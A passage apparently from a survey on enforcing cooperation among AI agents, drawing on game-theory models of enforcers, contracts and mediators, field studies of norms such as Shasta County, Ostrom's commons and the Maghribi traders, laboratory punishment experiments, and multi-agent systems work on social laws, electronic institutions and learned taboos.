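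An AI agent can send its opinion of a partner to a thousand others with almost no effort, so word of mouth may remain practical in far larger groups than it does among humans. But it still takes a lot of effort to verify that those thousand agents aren't copies run by one operator. A register of identities would solve that problem, but it is itself a rule-based system that takes a lot of effort to set up.

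### Paying somebody to punish

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) studied in *Sustaining Cooperation* when a group should have specialists do the punishing. In their basic model, each producer chooses how much to contribute, which benefits the others but lowers its own payoff. The group can also turn one producer into an enforcer, who contributes nothing but can give up some of its own payoff to harm anyone who contributes too little.

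In a game with 13 players and a discount factor of 0.25, a contribution of x costs the contributor x points and gives every other player √x points. If all 13 are producers, their strongest threat is to stop contributing forever after any lapse, which supports contributions of 9 points each and a total net gain of 351 points per round. If one of them instead becomes an enforcer who can inflict one point of harm for every point spent, the remaining 12 can sustain contributions of 16 points each. The total then rises to 384, even though the enforcer contributes nothing.

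The enforcer is effective because it weighs the points it gives up to punish once against what it will receive in all later rounds. The others give it 48 points per round, and the expected value of the later rounds is 16 points. It is therefore willing to spend up to 16 points on a punishment, which is exactly enough to cancel what a producer saves by contributing nothing.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that adding a boycott to the enforcer's punishment makes things worse if each point the enforcer gives up to punish takes at least one point from the offender. In their main model, producers cannot exclude only the offender, so a boycott also reduces what the enforcer receives, which gives it less reason to punish. The best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish the offender once, as harshly as it is willing to, while everyone else keeps cooperating.

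When punishment is less effective, the group should combine it with some pressure from the other members. If producers can exclude only the offender, ostracism is the best form of pressure. If punishment is very ineffective, the group does better without an enforcer. In the example, this is certain to be true if the first point the enforcer spends does less than about 0.19 points of harm. Larger groups and more patient players make an enforcer more worthwhile.

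Community enforcement is still needed to discipline the enforcer. If the enforcer fails to punish an offender, everyone stops contributing and the enforcer loses its income. In a larger system, senior enforcers can punish junior ones, so the threat of lost contributions is needed only to discipline those at the top.

This arrangement is also more robust to mistakes. When producers rely on contagion, one accidental lapse can start a general collapse. With an enforcer, a collapse requires a producer to lapse and then the enforcer to lapse too. If each lapses 1% of the time, independently, the chance of starting a collapse each time a producer acts falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. That would be a considerable advantage for AI agents that make frequent errors.

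The model allows for an enforcer that shirks, but not one that seizes property. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that real enforcers may take producers' property by force, and regard this as a similar problem at their level of abstraction. The threat that keeps the enforcer from shirking works only if members can stop cooperating, so it is weaker against a platform operator whose users' agents have nowhere else to trade.

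### Laws that most members break

Enforcers also need information, which they often get from ordinary members. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, modelled what happens when a law is much stricter than people are used to. The law sets an upper limit on some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion. People choose how to behave and are then paired at random. The authorities detect some violations themselves but learn of the rest only if a partner reports them. In the basic model, people who break the law cannot report others, because a report might draw attention to their own conduct.

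If the authorities detect 5% of violations themselves and 90% of people obey the law and report violators, a violator's chance of getting caught is about 90%. If only 20% obey, it drops to 24%, and the fine would have to be nearly four times as high to have the same expected cost. When a law turns most people into violators, few are left to report them, which encourages still more people to break it. Tightening the law gradually can work better, because at each stage most people already roughly comply and can report those who don't.

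In an extension of the model, people who break one law also stop reporting violations of another, so a very strict rule on a minor matter can ruin the enforcement of a law against something serious. Reporting is also weak when offenders mostly deal with one another, as smugglers do. A marketplace that relied on AI agents to report price-fixing would have this problem, because the agents best placed to report it would be in the cartel.

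### A contract for the dataset swap

Two agents can also change their own payoffs in advance by signing a contract. Suppose each agrees that if it sends junk and receives good data, it will pay the other 2.5 points. If both send junk, neither pays. The entries are again the payoffs to the agent that picks the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
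| **Defect** | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. As with a sanction, any payment above 2 points is enough. Because the payment goes to the victim, a cheated agent also ends up better off than if it had sent junk too. The agents don't need to meet again, know each other's history or trust each other. Both gain by signing, because each gets 3 points instead of 1.

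Agents have to trust whoever enforces the contract. Because the payment goes to the victim, agents have a reason to report cheating but also to invent it. A false claim that succeeded would raise an agent's payoff from 3 to 5.5 points. If the payment went to charity, agents would gain nothing from false claims, but victims would have no reason to pay for a hearing.

The enforcer must also be able to collect. If it can recover only 1 point from a defector, defecting against a cooperator still yields 4 points and the contract fails. The agents can avoid this by each depositing 2.5 points with a third party before the swap. Deposits also deter an operator that starts a thousand copies for a single round of cheating, because it would have to deposit 2,500 points first and would lose them all.

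Writing the contract can be harder than enforcing it. The agents have to define "junk" so that a court or a program can verify it. An agent may discover that a dataset is useless only after training on it, and may be unable to prove it even then. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every case. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to the difficulty of specifying an AI system's goals. An agent that pursues its goal literally might send data that pass the agreed test but are worthless.

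Two rival sellers could sign the same contract to keep their prices high. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but software that pays out automatically would enforce this one like any other.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that players can let choose their actions for them, and its choices depend on which players have done so. The computer scientists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory in the 2000s. A mediator cannot fine players or force them to use it.

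In the dataset swap, a mediator could announce that it will send good data on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it, and junk on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, delegating yields 3 points, while acting independently yields at most 1. If the other agent acts independently, delegating yields the same as sending junk, which is 5 points if the other agent sends good data and 1 if it sends junk. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting independently, and it is better whenever the other agent delegates.

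This resembles the programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves, except that the agents don't have to read each other's code. The mediator performs the act itself, so it doesn't have to investigate what happened or collect money. But it can help only with acts that the players can hand over to it. It could send a file or submit a bid, but it couldn't ensure that a human repairs a roof properly.

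A further difficulty in larger groups is that a single faulty agent can prevent cooperation for everyone. In the public goods game with four players and 20 tokens each, a mediator can pay in everyone's tokens if all four delegate, which leaves each with 32. If it also paid in when only three delegated, those three would end with 24 each instead of 20, but the fourth would end with 44, so everyone would rather be the one who stays out. The mediator therefore has to commit to paying in nothing unless all four delegate.

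### Identity, assets and trust

These models differ in how much they require players to have lasting identities, assets within reach, and somebody honest in charge.

| Model | Identity | Assets | Honesty of the third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law merchant | Permanent, so that a bad record lasts | Enough to pay damages without losing too much in transit | The judge finds the truth, and fees deter one kind of extortion |
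| Public classification | Buyers recognise the seller from one period to the next | None to seize, but the seller needs future sales | The source is neutral, and no enforcer is necessary |
| Specialised enforcer | The enforcer can identify an offender | Something the enforcer can harm | The enforcer is selfish but lives off the group's cooperation |
| Law with informants | Partners and authorities can identify a violator | Enough to pay the fine | The authorities act on every valid report |
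| Contract | Traceable until payment, or not needed with a deposit | More than 2 points in the dataset swap | The court or program judges correctly and pays out |
| Mediator | Only who has delegated in this game | None | The mediator does what it announced |

AI agents may fail the first two requirements together. In *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent could keep its money and abilities while discarding the identity tied to its debts and bad reputation. They compare this to companies using shell entities to put their assets beyond a court's reach. They respond to Hadfield's call for legal infrastructure for AI agents by proposing credentials that an agent cannot transfer or discard.

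Deposits and mediators depend less on such credentials, because the third party already holds the money or controls the action. But an operator that holds thousands of deposits may gain more by keeping them than from future fees. In that case, the operator's identity and assets matter more than those of the agents it serves.

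## Evidence from human communities and laboratory groups

People behave less predictably than the players in game theory, who punish a cheat only when they benefit from it. Some California ranchers feed a neighbour's stray cow for months and never send a bill, and students in a laboratory spend their own money to fine strangers they won't meet again. Field researchers have observed norms and law over years or decades, but they can rarely tell which of the two produced the behaviour they saw. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, but their games usually last only an hour or two.

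### Neighbours who ignored the law

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, a rancher and a farmer would use their land in the same way whichever of them the law favoured. To check this, Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, chose Shasta County in northern California because its elected board can "close the range" in part of the county. In open range, a cattle owner generally owes nothing if the animals wander onto unfenced land. In closed range, the owner must pay for the damage, careless or not. The board had closed the range in dozens of places since 1945, so people a few miles apart lived under opposite rules.

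Ellickson carried out 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982, with ranchers, farmers, owners of small rural plots, judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He also searched court files and compared aerial photographs from before and after one closure. All 28 landowners he interviewed had found somebody else's animals on their land at least once. He found no dispute in which whether the range was open or closed had changed how neighbours settled it.

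Neighbours followed two norms: owners should control their animals, and victims should put up with minor damage. A victim would telephone the owner, who would fetch the animal and apologise. If fetching it was too much trouble, the victim might keep it until the next round-up, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100 in feed. Neighbours could absorb these costs because they also shared fences, water and a volunteer fire department, and kept a rough mental account of favours across all of them. One man lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to a rancher's cattle and turned down the rancher's offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the rancher in his debt.

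People who repeatedly let their cattle stray face gossip first. If that fails, victims may drive the animals somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle. Complaints to officials come next, then requests for money, and finally lawsuits. In most years, nobody in the county sued over straying livestock.

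Coase therefore predicted the right outcome for the wrong reason. In his account, neighbours know the law and bargain around it with little effort or expense. In Shasta County, learning and using the law took too much effort and expense, so neighbours ignored it. Ellickson met nobody, including judges and lawyers, who had a complete working knowledge of the rules.

The norms had little effect on one large-scale rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. Ellis let his herds roam and did not care what the owners of small plots thought of him. They complained to the county cattlemen's association, but he did not care about its opinion either. One neighbour then sued him, settling for $400, and led an unsuccessful petition to close the range. Other residents reportedly stole his cattle. Gossip works on people who mind being talked about, such as the ranching families who had lived in the area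 for generations and planned to stay.

Ellickson acknowledges weaknesses in his interviews. He sought out people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or taken part in the political fights, and they were probably older and longer settled than their neighbours. He suspected that a few had altered their accounts to look better. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, a history of similar disputes in lands settled by the British, objects that Coase and Ellickson both explain behaviour with a flawed model of rational economic man. That objection concerns why the ranchers acted as they did and does not undermine the finding that they almost never sued.

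### Businesses that left the contract in the drawer

Many manufacturers also avoided the law, even though they could afford lawyers, whose cost might have deterred ranchers. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) draws on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. Buyers and sellers usually agreed on the goods and the price, then sent each other forms with contradictory small print and did not resolve the contradictions. One packaging manufacturer checked its orders and found that 60% to 75% of them, depending on the year, had produced no agreed terms or no binding contract.

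Under contract law, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller's lost profit, but all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. Contract disputes between private parties made up less than 5% of the civil cases filed in federal trial courts in fiscal year 1961.

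Other pressures mostly kept buyers and sellers to their agreements. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and buyers wanted good treatment in the next shortage. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. Some buyers sent report cards on each supplier to its top management, which could then discipline the staff responsible. Most of the products came with precise specifications and could be tested, so the two sides seldom had honest disagreements about whether the seller had performed, and custom could settle what counted as cheating.

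Courts still mattered. One maker of custom machines negotiated its contracts carefully because a customer had sued a competitor for more than half a million dollars. Macaulay also observed that the parties' legal position can influence a negotiation even if nobody mentions it, because demanding a right is different from begging for a favour. Legal scholars call this bargaining in the shadow of the law. Macaulay's evidence cannot show how much courts mattered, because a supplier who settles a complaint over the telephone may be protecting a friendship or may know how a judge would rule.

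Ellickson has a better answer to this problem, since his ranchers behaved alike under opposite trespass rules. But his comparison isolates only the effect of those rules. The rest of California's legal system applied to both groups, and ranchers who handled trespass themselves still called the authorities about cattle thieves. Neither study shows what neighbours or businesses would do without courts or police.

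Macaulay wrote decades later, in *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, that many other studies of manufacturers and their suppliers largely support his 1963 findings.

### Fisheries, forests and canals

Fishers cannot easily avoid sharing the sea with a cheat, whereas traders can stop dealing with one. A fishery is a common-pool resource, meaning that many people can use it and what one person takes is gone for the others. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that users would ruin such resources unless a government or a private owner took control.

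The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had made informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran, 18 performed well. In a later dataset of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers generally delivered water more fairly and stayed in better repair than those run by the government.

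Ostrom had hoped to find out which rules worked, but there were too many, including 112 about who could take what, and rules that succeeded in one place failed in another. She looked for broader regularities instead, and in 1990 she published eight design principles that describe what long-lived systems had in common and failed ones lacked.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 77 cases from later research. They split three of them in two, making eleven conditions. The totals below vary because few case studies covered every condition.

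| Condition | Successful cases that met it | Failed cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules on use suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
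| Monitors watch the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Sanctions start small and grow | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Small groups sit within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

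The widest gaps concern proportional benefits and monitors who answer to the users. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that illustrate the gap for monitors. In one, every household helped pay the guards, and the users supervised them. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and overharvesting became a problem. The evidence is weakest for nesting small groups within larger ones, and that result could more easily be due to chance.

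Graduated sanctions differ greatly from the punishments in the simplest models, such as grim trigger, in which one lapse ends cooperation forever. Ostrom's team found no group that used grim trigger. A farmer who takes water out of turn may have misread the schedule or be about to lose a crop, and the others will still need that farmer's labour on the canal next spring. A small first penalty shows the farmer that somebody noticed. But graduated penalties have no effect unless they are enforced. Of three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra that had such penalties on paper, only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well.

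None of these comparisons proves that the conditions cause success. One study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. The study concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. A rich fishery, by contrast, can make it easier for a community to afford monitors and meetings. Cox and colleagues also relied on each case author's judgement of what had happened, and about two-thirds of the studies they reviewed had set out to evaluate Ostrom's principles.

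Survivorship bias is a further problem. Ostrom started from systems that had lasted, and a group that fell apart before any researcher arrived is unlikely to appear in anybody's data. The failures in the table help, but they include only those that somebody found worth writing about. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of Ellickson's later book, notes that Ellickson does not explain where Shasta County's efficient norms come from, and suggests that societies with better norms may have conquered or absorbed the others. If so, the norms that researchers admire are what remained after many bad ones disappeared. A new population of AI agents that made its own norms would not have gone through that selection.

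Self-governing commons also rely on the state. One of Ostrom's principles is that the government leaves users free to make rules. Irrigation communities in northern New Mexico run their own canals but have long taken water disputes with each other to outside courts. Agreements that those courts reached more than a century ago still govern how the communities share water.

### Letters from the Maghribi traders

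Historians can study places where courts were weak to see whether reputation was enough to deter cheating. The economist Avner Greif found an example in the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the 11th century. They shipped goods to other merchants overseas, who sold them as agents and could easily lie about the price. Greif argued that an agent who cheated one Maghribi would lose the business of all of them. Merchants in 12th-century Genoa relied more on courts and on the threat that the victim alone would stop dealing with the cheat. Greif attributed the difference to culture, which was collectivist among the Maghribis and individualist in Genoa.

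Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition of traders punishing a cheat together, and that the Maghribis used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, which helped enforce contracts informally.

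Much of the argument concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a merchant in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Edwards and Ogilvie read one of his letters as evidence that his accusers had gone to a court of law. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that they relied on a translation, and that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered, including a reception hall. He points to Abūn's complaints that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success in keeping or widening his circle of associates, which suggests that gossip had harmed him severely and that clearing his name did not repair the harm.

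Among all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, Greif counts only four disputes between traders and their agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts. He had argued earlier, in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), that many of their legal examples had nothing to do with trade. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to show how important the law was. The papers come from a synagogue in Old Cairo, where people deposited writings that might mention God, but not systematically. Of the 818 known documents about these traders, most are letters and only 26 are court records.

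If the papers are that unrepresentative, the small number of lawsuits is weak evidence that courts mattered little, and it cannot show that they were central either. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Greif agrees that courts heard some commercial disputes, made cheating public, registered agreements and helped to define misconduct. On this account, courts helped to classify conduct and traders did much of the punishing, much as in Hadfield and Weingast's theory. The contrast with Genoa is harder to assess, because the two societies may have differed in many ways besides culture.

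### Paying to punish a stranger

Ostrom noticed that fishers and farmers monitored and punished one another even though the rewards for doing so were modest. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize organisation's summary of her work, describes how she used laboratory experiments to learn why and found that many people will pay to sanction free-riders.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2002. In it, 240 students played the public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. They played six rounds in which they could spend one token to take three from somebody else, and six without that option. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two students met twice.

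If three members pay in everything and the fourth pays nothing, the free-rider gains 12 tokens by holding back. The others can cancel that gain by spending four tokens between them on punishment. A selfish player would spend none, because any improvement in the free-rider's behaviour benefits only strangers in later rounds. Even so, 84% of the students punished somebody at least once, and about a third did so more than five times. In roughly three-quarters of cases, a student who had contributed more than average punished one who had contributed less than average.

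The threat of punishment raised contributions. In the last round with punishment, 39% of the students contributed all 20 tokens, while in the last round without it, 59% contributed nothing. Fehr and Gächter suspected that students punished out of anger, and when they described a free-rider to the students, most said they would feel quite angry. But the students were imagining a scene, so their answers do not prove that anger drove the punishments in the game.

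Punishment can also cost a group more than it gains. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had people share a simulated common-pool resource in groups of eight. When they let the players fine one another, the players overharvested less but spent so much on fines that the group kept little of the benefit. Groups that interact for longer can recover these costs. In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, using groups of three. In the longer game, groups that could punish ended up earning more than groups that could not, because after the early rounds the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep people cooperating.

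### Punishing the people who cooperate

Most early experiments took place in Western Europe and the United States. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities around the world. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishment again took three from the person punished.

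In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues called this antisocial punishment, and found it was rare in Boston and Nottingham and common in Muscat and Athens. When players could punish each other, contributions averaged 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. Some antisocial punishment was probably revenge by free-riders who had been fined in an earlier round and blamed the high contributors.

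Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. This suggests that informal punishment works best where people already trust legal institutions, which complicates any choice between norms and law. But sixteen groups of students are a small sample, and a third factor could explain the correlation.

In those games, players did not learn who had punished them. Nikos Nikiforakis changed this in 2008 by identifying the punishers and letting players retaliate. Players retaliated against about a quarter of the punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, and contributions fell. The ranchers of Shasta County also risked retaliation, which may be one reason they preferred gossip to an open demand for money.

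### Choosing an enforcer

In an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 students choose which rules to play under. The students played 30 rounds in seven populations of twelve. At the start of each round, each student joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. Each group then played a public goods game in which the pot grew by 60%, regardless of group size, and was shared equally among the members.

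Only about a third of the students chose the group with sanctions at first, and they earned less than the others, partly because they spent so much on punishing. As contributions in that group rose, its members began to earn more than those in the other group, and students began to switch. By the end, more than 90% had joined the group with sanctions, where members contributed nearly everything. The few who remained in the other group contributed almost nothing. Many of those who switched had been free-riders, but they adopted the new group's habits at once. So a good institution can spread without conquest if people can see how others are doing and are free to leave.

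Choice also mattered in Ostrom's laboratory, where some groups could talk and then decide whether to adopt a system of fines. Those that adopted one earned 90% of the maximum possible after paying the fines, more than groups earned under any other arrangement she tried.

Imposing a rule from outside can lead to less cooperation than letting people talk among themselves without one. Juan-Camilo Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar game in 2000 with Colombian villagers who used local forests. In five villages, the players could talk to one another between rounds. In five others, the experimenters announced a limit on harvesting, with a one in 16 chance of an inspection each round and a fine for anyone over the limit. The villagers under the regulation harvested more than those who could only talk. The experimenters kept inspections rare to be realistic, so the result is only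 weak evidence about rules that are well enforced.

Members can also pay for enforcement in advance, like taxpayers funding a police force. In a 2012 experiment by Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, students could pay to punish free-riders individually after seeing what everyone had done, or pay beforehand into a fund that punished free-riders automatically. The fund wastes money when everybody contributes, because members have already paid for it. Most students still chose it when it also punished those who contributed to the public good but not to the fund. That rule removed the second-order dilemma, since nobody could enjoy the fund's protection for free. It also made the fund hard to abandon, because the first member to stop paying would be punished.

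Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman studied human enforcers in a 2011 experiment with more than 1,500 members of farmers' cooperatives in Uganda. Some groups played a public goods game with no sanctions. In others, a single monitor, either chosen by lottery or elected by the group, could fine members. Contributions were higher with a monitor than without, and higher still when the farmers had elected the monitor. Baldassarri and Grossman attribute the extra contributions to the elected monitors' legitimacy rather than to harsher fines. The farmers who responded most to authority in the game also tended to cooperate more in their real cooperatives.

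That fits the evidence on forest guards, who did better work when they were accountable to the forest's users. In both settings, people obeyed a specialised enforcer more readily when they had some control over who it was.

### What the experimenter provides

In laboratory games, the experimenter acts as the legal system. The experimenter reports every contribution accurately, carries out every fine and pays everyone at the end. Players cannot hide their tokens, refuse to pay, sign up twice or bribe the person running the session. Peer punishment in these games is therefore less informal than it looks, because players decide whom to punish but rely on a perfectly honest authority to collect the fines.

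Accurate information may matter most to whether punishment sustains cooperation. In a 2010 study, Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Thöni gave players unreliable reports of one another's contributions. The players kept punishing even when the reports were poor, so they often punished people who had contributed, and punishment no longer did much to sustain cooperation. Unlike neighbours in a small valley, members of a large online market often cannot check the facts for themselves.

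The experiments also leave out most of what the field studies found to be important. The participants are anonymous students who have no history of favours, do not expect to need one another's help later, and do not have families who will be neighbours for generations. They are told the rules of the game, so they seldom have to work out what counts as a contribution. Most sessions end before anyone has time to invent a new way to cheat.

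Still, behaviour in these games is related to behaviour outside them. Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt ran public goods games in 2008 with people who fish a lake in north-eastern Brazil. Those who contributed more in the game also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape and grow.

### What people bring with them

Many of these results depend on facts about people that the researchers could take for granted. Four of these facts are not generally true of AI agents.

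These communities could rely on each person having one lasting body and name. Ranching families in Shasta County feared that one discourtesy would permanently damage the family name. When merchants stopped writing to Abūn, he could not take on a new identity. Communities also need to count their members. Ostrom's most successful communities knew who was entitled to use the resource, and an election among Ugandan farmers gave each farmer one vote. An operator who can run a thousand copies of an agent could outvote everyone else or claim a thousand shares of a common water supply.

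**Anger at cheats and shame at being caught.** The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished even when they could not profit from it, and this willingness makes a threat believable even in a single meeting. Most people also dislike being punished or talked about, apart from any money they may lose. The usual sanctions failed on Frank Ellis because he did not care. An AI agent will punish a cheat at a loss to itself, or respond to criticism, only if its training or instructions lead it to do so. Human emotions can also do harm, and an agent without a taste for revenge might avoid the antisocial punishment that ruined cooperation in Athens.

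**People in these studies had property or income to lose.** Victims in Shasta County could retaliate against an offender's cattle, Macaulay's suppliers depended on future orders, and the students were playing for money they wanted to keep. Losing access to a fishery is also a serious penalty because people need to eat. An AI agent has no such needs, and any money it handles usually belongs to its principal. A fine will change the agent's behaviour only if the agent is designed to avoid losses or the principal corrects it.

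**Slow reproduction.** Human communities usually gain members a few at a time, and established members can teach newcomers the norms. In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, free-riders who moved to the group with sanctions met people who were already enforcing its norms. Shasta County was growing quickly when Ellickson visited, and even that growth strained its customs somewhat. Most of the people who called county officials about stray animals owned small plots and had little experience of rural life. They arrived over several years, whereas an operator can more than double a market's membership in an afternoon by adding agents.

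## Simulated agents with built-in rules and learned norms

Software agents lack some of the reasons people have for following rules, such as protecting a family's reputation or needing to eat, so whoever builds a society of agents has to give them reasons. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 1990s. At first they wrote the rules and built agents or platforms that obeyed them automatically. Later they trained agents by trial and error to find out when agents would learn to enforce rules on one another. Designs for language model agents now borrow from both approaches.

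### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed that designers choose rules in advance and program every agent to obey them. For example, robots crossing a warehouse floor on separate errands could all follow traffic laws, such as keeping to the right. The alternatives are to have a central computer plan every move or to have the robots negotiate whenever two of them meet.

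A social law in this sense is a set of restrictions on what agents may do. It has to prevent conflicts but still let the agents reach their goals. Say the floor has ten rows of ten squares, and every robot must follow the same loop through all 100, in the same direction and at the same speed. The robots can't collide, but one that needs the square directly behind it has to travel 99 squares to get there. A network of one-way lanes would shorten most trips, but it would need further rules for the crossings.

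If one firm builds all the robots, it can make them obey a law. Shoham and Tennenholtz also considered programs written by different people, some of whom might not build the law in. Keeping to the right is a convention, so even a selfish robot will do it once the others do. A law that gives priority to urgent deliveries is harder to sustain, because a robot gains by treating every delivery as urgent.

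### Platforms that check every message

Electronic institutions place the rules in the platform where agents interact rather than in the agents themselves. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues present these institutions as a computational counterpart of conventional ones. In *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues explain that the institutions define what agents may and may not do, and in what circumstances.

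A designer first wrote a specification with a tool called ISLANDER. For an auction, the specification would list the roles (buyer, seller and auctioneer) and define a shared vocabulary for their messages. It would then divide the auction into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment, and state which role could send which message at each point in a scene. Other rules would control movement between scenes, so that a buyer could not bid before registering or leave without paying for what it had won.

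*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) introduced software that could run any such specification. Every message between agents went through AMELI. When an agent sent a bid, AMELI checked that the sender was a buyer, that bidding was open and that the bid had the right form. Only a valid bid went through and changed the state of the auction. The checks did not depend on who had programmed the agent or how it had chosen its bid, so agents built by strangers could take part.

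That independence also limits what the platform can enforce. Two buyers who have secretly agreed to keep their bids low will still send valid messages, and so will a seller who lies about the goods.

Blocking invalid messages is a form of regimentation. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* surveys the wider field, which also studies agents that can break rules and face penalties. But if the designer also writes the agents' decision rules, those rules largely determine in advance whether a penalty will work.

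### Practice at punishing

Reinforcement learning leaves more of that question open, because the designer does not tell the agents how to respond to a rule. The agents start by acting at random, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained populations of twelve agents, eight of which shared a small grid world at a time. The agents ate berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous, and starting 100 steps after eating one, an agent earned only 1 point from each berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the harm.

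The agents could also fire a punishing beam at one another. Köster and colleagues compared a world without rules to one in which eating the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent broke the taboo, the others saw it change colour and could then earn a reward by punishing it.

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that broke no taboo | −20 | −35 | −55 |
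| An agent that broke a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. Once they had learned, they earned more points in total than agents without the taboo, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Each correct punishment took 20 points from the group, about as many as a poisoned agent loses over seven berries.

A further version of the world also made one harmless berry taboo. This "silly rule" had no direct benefit, since agents gave up safe food and fired beams over harmless behavior. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules and divided the training into ten periods. Populations with the silly rule nevertheless earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correction for ten comparisons.

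The paper attributes the benefit of a second taboo to practice. Agents use the same skill to chase and hit an offender whichever berry it ate, but they must learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. A second taboo gives them more offenders to practise on, so they become better at punishing, and swift punishment makes it easier for everyone to learn what to avoid.

To test this, Köster and colleagues took agents out of their groups at various stages of training and put each in an empty room with one berry or one other agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish an offender and more likely to avoid the poisonous berry. Among populations trained with only the useful rule, those that punished more readily early on ate much less poison later (correlation −0.86). The correlation was weaker with the silly rule (−0.46) and could have been due to chance.

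An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), also varied the difficulty of the task. The silly rule's benefit tended to be larger when there were more kinds of berry or the poison took longer to act, but it did not grow steadily, and as the number of agents rose from six to ten, it peaked at eight. The gain in total reward appeared only in the middle of training. A more lasting benefit was that populations with the silly rule did not relapse into punishing innocent agents, which some of the others did.

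*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) had already suggested a different reason why silly rules might help. Members of a group need to know whether it still enforces its important rules, but serious violations may be rare. Silly rules give them more chances to see whether enforcement is working. The agents in the paper's model already know how to punish, so the benefit comes from information rather than practice. A language model that can already follow an instruction to report offenders may also gain little from practice, but it could still learn from seeing whether others act on its reports.

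Köster and colleagues' agents punished out of self-interest, but only because the game gave them 15 points each time they hit an offender. That reward removed the second-order dilemma, and the colour change made clear who was guilty. Köster and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 version that the experiment supplied the rules and did not show how they might emerge.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

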